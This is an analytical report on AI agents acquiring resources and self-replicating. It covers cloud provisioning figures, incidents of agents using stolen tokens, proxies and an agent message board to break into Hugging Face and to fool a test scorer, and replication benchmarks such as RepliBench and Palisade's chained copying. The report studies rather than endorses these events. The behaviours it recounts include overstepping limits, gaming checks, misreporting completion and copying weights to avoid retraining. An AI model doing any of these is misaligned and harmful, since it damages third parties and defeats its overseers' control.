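The published figures show who pays more clearly than who authorized the resource or how long it lasted. The companies did not measure credentials, payment or revocation, so the table's entries for these are mostly inferences from how the services normally work.

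| What the figure counts | Who authorized it | Whose credential | Who pays | Who can revoke it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New databases on Neon (Databricks) | Not published | The customer's | The customer | The customer or Databricks | Not published |
| Deployments (Vercel) | Not published | The customer's | The customer | The customer or Vercel | Not published |
| Agents on an internal platform (CNA) | Anthropic, with software screening each action | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not published |
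| Claude's tool calls through the API (Anthropic) | A person appears involved in 73% | The customer's for the model; unknown for other services | The customer for the model; unknown for other services | Anthropic for the model; unknown for other services | Not published, though 0.8% of actions appear irreversible |

If someone asks an application-building service for a recipe website, the service may create the database under its own Neon account. The service then pays Neon and can delete the database, and the person who asked for the website may not know that Neon exists. Account statistics would count the service as the customer, even though the database serves that person.

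### Routine, rare and unmeasured provisioning

In the next table, "routine" means that published data or the normal operation of widely used products show agents doing something often. "Rare" means that few cases are public. There may be more self-funded agents than anyone has reported, because such an agent has little reason to announce itself.

| Kind of provisioning | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
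| Databases and branches | Routine | 80% and 97% of new ones on Neon in October 2025 (Databricks) |
| Website and program deployments | Routine | More than half on one platform in June 2026 (Vercel) |
| Sub-agents | Routine, but with no overall count | A standard feature of the main programming agents |
| Credentials requested from a person | Routine | 12% of the occasions when Claude Code stopped itself (Anthropic) |
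| Hosting paid for from an agent's own earnings | Rare | A few cases, none with independently checked accounts |
| Virtual machines and GPU servers | Unmeasured | Single cases, such as the $6,531 AWS bill |
| Keys and machine identities that agents create | Unmeasured | Documentation showing that agents can create them |
| New accounts and purchases | Unmeasured | Services from Cloudflare and Stripe that allow them |
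| Resources left running after a task | Unmeasured | Single cases and tools sold to find them |

The routine kinds of resource are mostly cheap, and many are easy to delete. A database on a free plan or a test branch costs almost nothing, and companies like Neon and Vercel designed their products so that software could create them quickly. The unmeasured kinds include the most expensive and longest-lasting ones, such as GPU servers and forgotten keys. Neon's 80% figure doesn't show how often agents create these.

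### What cloud providers could count

Cloud companies already hold much of the missing information. To charge a customer, AWS has to know what kind of machine ran and when it started and stopped. Its CloudTrail log records which credential launched the machine. AWS could use these records to publish how many machines agents launch in a month, what share have GPUs, and how many are still running after a day or a month. CloudTrail also records new keys, so AWS could report how many keys agents create and how many remain valid long after their last use.

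Cloud companies can't easily tell an agent's requests from its user's. When a programming agent uses its developer's key, AWS receives a correctly signed request, just as it would if she had typed the command herself. Harness makers could have their software label every request, and cloud companies could then count the labeled ones. This would identify most ordinary agents, though anyone could remove the label. An agent with an identity separate from its user's would be easier to count, and its access would be easier to revoke.

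Accounts and purchases would be easier to measure, because Stripe and Cloudflare have built channels specifically for agents. Stripe could publish how many services users add through Stripe Projects, how much they spend, and how often someone raises a spending limit. Cloudflare knows how many temporary accounts agents open and how many a person takes over within the 60 minutes. The fraction that nobody takes over would be a rare direct measure of how often agents publish work that no person chooses to keep.

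No single company can see a whole task. In the reminder-server example, the model provider receives the conversation, which includes the agent's request for a machine and the identifier AWS returned. AWS knows how long the machine ran and what it cost, but not why the agent wanted it. Matching the two companies' records by that identifier would link the developer's request to the machine and its bill. The conversation may contain private code and customer data, so the companies would have to match records without exchanging the full text. The developer's harness already has the conversation and can look up the bill with her credentials. A survey of developers who volunteered these records could therefore answer many of the same questions on a smaller scale.

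## When agents took resources nobody had granted

The agents behind the figures from Neon, Vercel and GitHub mostly used accounts that customers had given them. Unauthorized acquisition appears far less often in public records, and nearly all the well-documented cases come from companies training or testing models. In the largest case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began working together without permission during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company, using other people's keys, accounts and machines. In an earlier case, developers say their agent ROME used their training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

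### ROME

A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME for programming and other work with tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, is mostly about training methods and covers the incident in two paragraphs of a section on safety data.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. They included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do huge numbers of calculations to earn newly issued coins. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed the model starting the commands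 that led to the traffic.

According to the paper, the agent mined cryptocurrency on GPUs reserved for training, which left less computing power for training and raised its cost. The agent also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone outside get past the firewall. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

The published evidence is thin. The paper includes no logs and does not give the number of GPUs, the hours of mining or the amount earned. It reports no replica on another machine. It also does not say whose wallet would have received the coins, and knowing that would help explain the behavior. If the agent generated a new wallet and kept the key, it may have been trying to hold money. If it copied an address from a sample program, it was more likely repeating something from its training data.

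Press reports were more confident about the motive. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes the mining as a "side hustle". According to The Cryptonomist (2026), the agent appears to have concluded that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. A forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, makes the same claim. The paper doesn't make that claim or quote any of the agent's reasoning. It calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" could mean that the agent sought resources as a means to something else, but "side effects" suggests that it wasn't seeking them. In reinforcement learning, a behavior can also persist because the scoring doesn't penalize it, and the paper doesn't report how the mining episodes scored.

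A commenter on the forum post also noticed that the passage is in the part of the paper about preparing data, so the agent may have been one of the existing models that produced examples for ROME to learn from. The passage refers to reinforcement learning, which suggests the agent was ROME, but it isn't clear which model it was. Another commenter quoted a statement attributed to Alibaba, according to which a model investigating abnormal processor use on a server decided to simulate a miner inside an isolated sandbox, with no effect on anything outside. This seems to conflict with the paper, in which the behavior left the sandbox, recurred over several runs and cost money. The statement may describe only one episode, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Neither Alibaba nor the research team immediately answered Axios' questions.

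The case is reasonable evidence that an agent ran unauthorized programs on its developers' hardware, but poor evidence that it wanted money. In response, the team wrote training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job where changing protected system files looks like a shortcut, and paired them with examples of safe solutions.

### OpenAI's agents in May and June

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Agents had taken smaller things over the previous two months. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, is the fullest account. The other main source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

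METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objects that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms.

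OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which are supposed to have little or no internet access. It gave the agents access to Artifactory, a package store on its internal network, so that they could download and install software. The agents shared one credential for it.

On May 12, an agent in a training run could not access a protein data file it needed. It saved a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the store also served as a message board. They used the credential OpenAI had given them, so they did not have to break into anything.

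The next day, an agent that needed the same file and had limited internet access used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token. On May 26, other agents found six more exposed tokens. They used the tokens to create a storage area on Hugging Face and then a small web proxy, a program that fetches pages for someone else. Their first request through the proxy was a Google search for a file they had been trying to download. Within 20 minutes, they had used a second Hugging Face account to start another proxy.

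The tokens worked, but they belonged to people who had not agreed to their use, like the colleague's password in the bicycle example. The agents now had a program running outside OpenAI's network, on an account OpenAI did not control. The program only forwarded requests, so it was not a replica. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these proxies to the attack in July.

Agents next took resources during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a secret piece of text called the "flag". On June 26, agents in this test exploited a flaw in the package store and created two administrator accounts there, which lasted nine days. A security alert on June 27 led staff to the test, but those on call decided they did not need to stop it. The agents' heavy use of the store crashed it on July 4. OpenAI then found the intrusion,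 took the store offline and built a new one.

### The July attack

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and METR reports that the new experiments launched at least tens of thousands of agents. By July 8, some had found another way to reach the internet through the package store and had set up a new message board. Over the next few days they collected resources belonging to several owners. The table includes the earlier cases for comparison.

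| What the agents took or created | Whose it was | Apparent purpose | How long they had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six exposed tokens and two proxies on Hugging Face | Hugging Face users | Finding a missing file | At least an hour on May 26 |
| Two administrator accounts on the package store | OpenAI | Running commands and sharing results | June 26 to July 5 |
| A container at Modal, a cloud company | One of Modal's customers | Reaching the internet and running code | July 9 to 13 |
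| A storage account at "Organization 1" | One of its users | Storing keys, data and attack files | July 9 to 13 |
| 14 exposed tokens | Hugging Face users | Reaching private datasets | July 10 to about July 13 |
| 41 containers that process datasets, and keys found in them | Hugging Face | Learning how the test was scored | July 11 to 13 |
| More accounts, containers and network equipment | OpenAI | Completing test tasks | Until July 20 at the latest |

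The container at Modal was probably the most useful of these for staying connected. It belonged to a customer who had left a test application open to the internet, and Modal says its platform was not compromised. The agents used the container as a relay to services they could not easily reach from OpenAI's network. They left files in the storage account, whose credential was already exposed in a public archive. OpenAI does not name the company involved.

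Some agents also tried to create their own Hugging Face accounts. METR reports that the site sometimes rejected them as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any successful sign-up. One agent, however, found 14 working tokens in a public dataset.

The agents used the tokens to upload datasets designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information and, later, run commands. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one container to having administrator-level access in several clusters of machines. They installed a small program that checked for new instructions every five seconds, copied four private code repositories, and used a stolen key to connect the container at Modal to Hugging Face's private network.

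On July 19, agents running a different internal model found secret signing material that earlier agents had stolen and left in OpenAI's package store. They used it to make themselves administrators again, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. From there they reached OpenAI's cloud account, where they read 956 stored secrets and created load balancers that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI's responders eventually deleted 22 administrator accounts and shut down six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created.

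Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It locked the agents out on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. It found the connection through an investigation that began with an alert about the agents inside its own systems. OpenAI had also missed earlier chances, because one of its teams had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access around May 26.

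### What the agents were after

OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, with agents searching for the answers to their tasks instead of solving them. METR gives a more specific explanation. Many of the agents had worked out that their tasks were impossible, and within hours they had also found a way to calculate the flags. But they believed the test's automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

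METR's explanation fits the messages better, though in both accounts the agents wanted to pass the test. OpenAI had not set up the transcript check that the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

The agents' written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their assignment. They joined anyway because they thought the board's research would be useful and because they tended to help other agents. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% took part. At least one refused after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious.

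Some agents acted against their own interests. To find out how the scorer worked, several planted scripts that would report back to the board after the agents' runs had ended. A faulty script could make an agent fail its task, and the agent would no longer be running when the information arrived. Others risked breaking the program they had to attack so that the board could learn from the result. "Recruiters" looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to volunteer. But the agent that had suggested the scripts removed its own script minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its score was too high.

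OpenAI's report does not mention any agent copying weights or running a model on a machine it had taken. That does not show that none tried, and replication was not among the seven questions METR investigated. The number of agents on the board grew from one to about 1,200, but OpenAI had started all of them, and the board was only a way of recruiting them. The small program on Hugging Face's servers carried out instructions but had no model of its own, so it was not an agent.

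Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. The main coordinators were among those that stopped, and the attack faded. The agents depended on OpenAI because none of the stolen accounts or machines could keep an agent going after its run on OpenAI's systems had ended.

### Tests at Anthropic and AISI

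On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests were misconfigured and the incidents dated back to April. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The agents gained access and a little computing power that nobody had granted them. A package like this spreads code to other people's machines, as a worm does, but it becomes a replica of the agent only if it carries a model or can reach one and run it in a loop.

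AISI reported 19 unauthorized actions in its own cyber tests, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the actions had been spread randomly across runs, they would have affected about 18 runs, so they seem to have been concentrated in a few. An agent that oversteps once may be more likely to do so again, or one episode may involve several actions. With so few runs, the true rate for the same tests could plausibly be from about 5% to 14%.

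AISI's count is useful mainly because it includes the runs without incident. Alibaba's team did not publish how many episodes it ran, and METR's report gives OpenAI's total only as "at least tens of thousands". METR also notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, so the behavior is not unique to OpenAI's training.

### Training, tests and customer use

Most of these cases occurred outside ordinary use. ROME and OpenAI's agents in mid-May were in training, and OpenAI later found cases in which training had rewarded overstepping. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time and received a positive score. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the model that led the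 attack on Hugging Face.

In July, OpenAI ran its models without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, because it was measuring the most they could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers can use, with its safeguards reduced. OpenAI also gave some agents far more time to think than its products do, and those with the most time were more likely to join the message board.

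OpenAI has tried to estimate how much its normal safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness it uses for Codex customers cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. The model that checks risky commands in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. These are the company's own results, but it's plausible that clear instructions and a second model make a large difference. Even if a rate like AISI's 8% fell a hundredfold, agents would still overstep in about 800 of every million runs. Most customers don't ask agents to break into programs, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower, but nobody has published it.

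The known cases from customer use look different from the tests. The DN42 agent ran up its bill with a key its operator had supplied. Axios also mentions an OpenClaw agent, built by an engineer named Dan Botero, that decided without prompting to look for a job. This is closer to self-funding than anything in the tests, but looking for work doesn't involve taking anyone's resources.

### From small resources to larger ones

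Customers often see agents behave well. Claude Code often stops to ask for a missing credential, and Anthropic's screening software blocks very few actions by the company's internal agents. A customer whose agents have handled a thousand databases and keys without trouble might conclude that it is safe to give them a large budget or a GPU cluster.

This inference assumes that the agents stayed within their limits even when nobody was checking, that their good behavior comes from tendencies that will also guide them when they have more resources, and that having more resources won't give them a new reason or opportunity to overstep.

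The third premise is doubtful. A test database offers an agent little to gain by misusing it, and the owner can take it back at once. Let *g* be what an agent would gain by keeping a resource against its owner's wishes, *l* what it would lose if caught, and *p* the chance of getting caught. An agent that weighed these would overstep only if

(1 − p)g > pl.

Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of getting caught, which would cost it $100. It would give back a database worth $5 but keep a machine worth $50,000. An agent that would never overstep would also give back the database, so observers can't tell from that case which kind of agent they are watching.

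The same problem appears in the probabilities. Suppose a restrained agent never oversteps, while an opportunistic one does so in a fraction *d* of sessions. After *n* orderly sessions, the odds that the agent is restrained have grown by a factor of

1/(1 − d)ⁿ.

If *d* is one in a thousand, 5,000 orderly sessions multiply the odds by about 150. If the opportunist never takes small resources, *d* is zero and the factor stays at 1, however many sessions there are. Even 150 is too high, because copies of one model doing similar work are not independent tests.

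Agents have exceeded their permissions for very small gains. Some used strangers' tokens to look for a missing file, and hundreds attacked a company to pass a test they could already have passed. For agents like these, *d* is above zero even when there is little to gain, so an orderly record gives some information. But these cases also undermine the first premise, because the agents broke limits on ordinary resources such as a package store and an internet connection.

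A defender of the inference can answer that these agents were trying to finish tasks, not to survive or gain power, so they might have had no use for a GPU cluster that their task did not need. Much of the evidence from July supports this. Agents gave up their own runs to help the board. One that was running low on budget handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more budget, which kept the work going without extending the first agent's run. When Hugging Face canceled the stolen keys, one agent considered making a new token but decided to wait, and another told the board that its token no longer worked. Another mistook the cancellation for a service outage, so these reactions don't show that the agents accepted losing access, but none of them looks like a fight to stay running.

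I don't find this very reassuring, because the motive to finish a task gets stronger as the task gets bigger.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents took resources mainly when they could not finish their work by permitted means, and the value of the resources seems to have mattered much less. If a customer's agents have never taken unauthorized resources, that may only show that most of their tasks were possible.

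METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of its investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot. That seems fair even if no agent cared about its own survival, because an agent with a harder task and more computing power could do more damage for the same reason.

The difference between doing a task and surviving also shrinks when the task has no end. Suppose the bicycle workshop's agent has instructions to make sure every customer gets a reminder, and the developer cancels its key. An agent that puts the task above her decision might look for another key or move the reminder program to someone else's server. It would then be keeping itself running without her permission, although its only goal was to send the reminders.

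## What tests of autonomous replication have found

After the developer cancels its key, the reminder agent could keep working only if it got itself running on another machine. OpenAI reported no agent doing this in July, but nobody had asked those agents to try. In tests where other researchers did ask, recent models could break into a prepared computer, install a model there and start it. In May 2026, a model small enough for a single GPU copied itself onto three computers in a row. However, several steps that were easy in these tests would be hard on the open internet, and some of the best-known figures are for one model installing a different one.

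### RepliBench

AISI published *RepliBench* in April 2025. It splits the four parts of replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. Each family covers one job, often at several levels of difficulty. For example, the security measures in the family on stealing weights range from weak to strong. AISI ran the tests in a sandbox and simulated outside services where it could, so an agent signing up for Amazon's cloud service faced simulated email and text-message checks.

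Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best, with a pass@10 score above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest variants. AISI concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if they improved in the areas where they still fell short or had human help.

The models did best on tasks with a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, rent suitably sized machines and send cryptocurrency. They could also write programs that spread by themselves, copy model weights past simple security, and sometimes persuade simulated people to give them money.

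Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity document. Many tried to draw the document from scratch with basic graphics software, but the results were far too crude. AISI expected scores on this task to rise substantially because image generators had improved since the test, so this result is probably out of date. The models also struggled to get past more realistic protections for model weights and to set up agents that would keep running reliably.

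Some of the low scores may reflect reluctance rather than inability. AISI saw models report finishing tasks they had not started, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skip steps that seemed ethically dubious. Such reluctance offers some protection when a provider hosts the model and controls its training, but much less when the model is open-weight, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away.

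### What a 50% score means

Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

Setting this to one half gives

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067.

An agent can therefore reach 50% while failing 14 of 15 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have done far better in some families, since "over 50%" includes a perfect score, but its result does not mean that it could reliably do three-quarters of the jobs.

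Ten attempts is a fair allowance for some steps and too generous for others. An agent that misconfigures a rented machine can delete it and start again for a few cents, whereas a failed attempt to steal weights may set off an alarm. Suppose an agent keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught, and each failure leads to its capture with probability *h*. Its chance of eventual success, *S*, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing unnoticed and being back where it started:

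S = p + (1 − p)(1 − h)S.

Solving for *S* gives

S = p/(p + (1 − p)h).

If each attempt has a 6.7% chance of success (*p* = 0.067) and the agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, it succeeds 42% of the time when one failure in ten gets it caught, and 13% of the time when half of them do. An attentive owner can therefore reduce a serious threat to a minor one, even if the agent's skill stays the same.

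### The rise since 2023

AISI has also run 11 of the 20 families on older and newer models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. These are success rates, so they are not directly comparable with the pass@10 scores.

The increase was uneven. The five best models of late summer 2025 were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. An average score does not show this difference. AISI adds that the tasks are simplified versions of real actions, and that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

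Those results are now over a year old, and developers have less reason to publish newer ones. Anthropic's safety policy once made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. Developers can still run the tests, but outsiders increasingly depend on universities, governments and independent groups for results.

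### Copying on instruction and under pressure

*RepliBench* tests the steps of replication separately. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested whether agents could make a whole copy of themselves. In their first study, described in BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they gave two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a harness with tools and told each model to copy itself. Over ten trials, Llama produced a separate working copy in 50% and Qwen in 90%.

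The agents usually began by exploring the machine to learn how their own software worked. They then made a plan and changed it when files were missing or programs conflicted, sometimes shutting down other programs or restarting the computer. This is good evidence that the models could solve ordinary deployment problems. The percentages are rough because each model had only ten trials. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen.

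In one scenario, the agent was supposed to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself first. The researchers had built that response into the task, though it resembles self-preservation. In another scenario, they told the agent to make a copy that would also copy itself. In a later Fudan study, a smaller model, Qwen2.5 32B, reached 70%. Air and colleagues note that the agent in that study had direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to buy or break into anything.

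Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They gave the agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that starts and stops copies of programs on request, and put them under pressure, such as a heavy workload or a threatened shutdown. According to Air and colleagues, over half of the models tested tried to replicate.

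Tests should count copies made under heavy load separately from copies made under threat of shutdown, because a combined total is a poor measure of how often agents resist shutdown. An agent that starts another copy to share a backlog of requests is doing what many companies set their clusters to do automatically, and an owner who objects to the cost can delete the copy. But an agent that starts a copy because someone is about to shut it down is working against the owner's decision.

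Other researchers have carefully built situations that provoke such behavior. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. These findings are compatible, because an agent may need a strong reason to copy itself, and most tasks do not provide one.

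Agents can also spread software other than copies of themselves. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports on an Anthropic test in which three copies of one Claude model, with competing goals for the same piece of software, deployed self-replicating malware against each other.

### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could break into another machine and copy a model onto it. In the main experiment, Air and colleagues put an agent and its target in separate containers on a GPU server. The target ran a website with one deliberate security flaw. They instructed the agent, in a single prompt, to take control of the target and set up a model and a harness there. The agent had to find the flaw by itself. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

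The table gives results for the first target. The last two columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 43 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 97% | 81% |
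| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 50 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 of 127 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 94% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 of 59 | 58% | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate is 33% without refusals but about 15% over all runs. Opus 4.6 refused only four times, and its rate falls from 81% to about 73% when refusals are counted. The rates without refusals are more useful for judging what a model could do if someone got it to cooperate, and the rates over all runs for judging what it did with these prompts. Qwen3.6-27B's rate without refusals is also 33%, but with so few runs, its rate and GPT-5.4's could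 each plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%.

The hosted models improved almost entirely at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. GPT-5 broke in 45 times but never started the model. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but far better at transferring the weights, installing the software and getting the model to answer.

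People pay agents to do this kind of work. A company that wants to run its own model on a rented server needs an agent to move large files, fix software conflicts and check that the model responds. Training a model to do these things for customers is therefore likely to raise its score on tests like Palisade's, even if the developer never trains it to replicate.

The Qwen models often failed to delegate. The first agent was supposed to break into the target and then start a sub-agent to do the copying, so that the copying would begin with an empty context window. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs but started the sub-agent in only 15 of them.

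### Whose weights the agents copied

Agents running on Claude or GPT cannot access their own weights, so Palisade had them copy the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had placed on the starting machine. Opus 4.6 installed this other company's model in 81% of its runs and never copied itself.

After Opus succeeds, the new machine runs a Qwen agent, which is as likely to take the next machine as any other Qwen agent. An agent on a hosted model could therefore leave behind a weaker successor that the hosted model's provider cannot switch off.

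In some runs, the agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, where they are public, instead of copying them from the starting machine. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. Obtaining weights is therefore hardly an obstacle for an agent that will accept an open-weight model.

An agent that can't access its own weights might also try to train a successor on its own output. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested several ways for small language models to reproduce, including copying their weights with random changes and training a "child" model on their own text. The small models could reproduce and adapt over generations, but Hintze considers training a child this way technically and economically infeasible for a large model for now.

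### Chains of copies

Palisade also tested whether a copy could take over another machine. The researchers saved the state of a target after a successful run, started the copy from there and gave it a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of these second-stage runs and 6% of third-stage runs, again leaving out refusals. If each stage gets one try and the rates are independent, a whole chain succeeds with probability

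0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about once in a thousand. A real copy could try again after a failure, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how much a chain depends on retries.

In another experiment, Air and colleagues rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B running on the first. The model took over the second machine, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, though the researchers had configured each machine with the address of the next. They ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. They describe one such run and do not say how many others failed, so it shows that the chain is possible but not how often it would work.

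Palisade's public simulator extrapolates the results to a much larger population. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Opus produced 13,000 replicas in the simulator within twelve hours. The simulator assumes that copies never run out of targets and keep succeeding at the measured rate, and Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

A simple calculation comes close to that number. If every copy attacks a new machine in each round and succeeds with probability *s*, one agent becomes on average

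(1 + s)ⁿ

agents after *n* rounds. Twelve hours allow 16 rounds of 45 minutes. With *s* at 0.81, the total is about 13,300.

But the copies in Palisade's experiment ran Qwen. If the original Opus agent keeps succeeding 81% of the time and each Qwen copy succeeds 19% of the time, 16 rounds produce only about 65 copies. At the 9% or 6% success rates measured for later stages, there would be even fewer. Reaching 13,000 would require copies as capable as Opus, which an agent cannot make without Opus's weights.

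### Small models on cheap devices

Most computers cannot run the models in Palisade's test. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, reported tests on much weaker hardware, such as cheap Android TV boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarizes three results. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. A model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 Android boxes at once. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, completed the copying cycle on a network of eight simulated devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials.

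A model running across the boxes produced only 0.39 tokens per second, so an agent would need about a day and a half to write 50,000 tokens. The Russian article *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) compares such a swarm with Kimwolf, a network of over two million infected devices, and reports that all of those devices together would have the computing power of about 40 specialized AI chips, the number in five eight-GPU servers.

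The researchers deliberately gave the simulated devices an open connection with no password, so the model did not have to break in. They acknowledge that this makes the result an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, the model directing the copying, so it stayed on a separate server. Shutting down that server would have ended the spread, regardless of what was already running on the eight devices.

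Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right about the hacking, and largely right about self-replication in the sense used here, because GLM-5.2 never copied itself onto the devices. His objection does not affect the finding that a small model can set up unfamiliar hardware, a task that earlier tests had identified as a weak point.

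According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic roughly estimates that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Such a model would still have to get past real security and run at a usable speed.

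Researchers in Toronto and Cambridge and at the company ServiceNow built a prototype that deals with one of these gaps. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, their experimental virus runs its AI model on the GPUs of the computers it infects, so it doesn't need a separate server to plan its next step. It does need to infect computers that have GPUs.

### How component scores combine

An agent has to complete every necessary step to replicate, so the chances multiply. If there are five independent steps and the agent succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes all five with probability

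0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Retries quickly raise an agent's chance of passing all five steps. If each try at a step has an 80% chance of success, two tries give a 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 chance of passing that step, and the chance of passing all five is 0.96⁵, or about 82%. But if one step is impossible for the agent, its chance of passing all five is zero, no matter how many retries it has or how well it does on the other four.

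The identity check in *RepliBench* was a major obstacle because an agent that could never pass it could not replicate by any route that required a bank account. But a blocked step prevents replication only if the agent has no way around it, and an agent may find a seller that doesn't require the check or a person who will take it on the agent's behalf.

The number of tries matters even more when the agent is unreliable. Suppose an agent scores 50% on pass@10 for each of the four parts of replication. It would complete all four in about one in 16 attempts at the whole job if it had ten tries at each part, but in only about one in 50,000 if it had one try at each.

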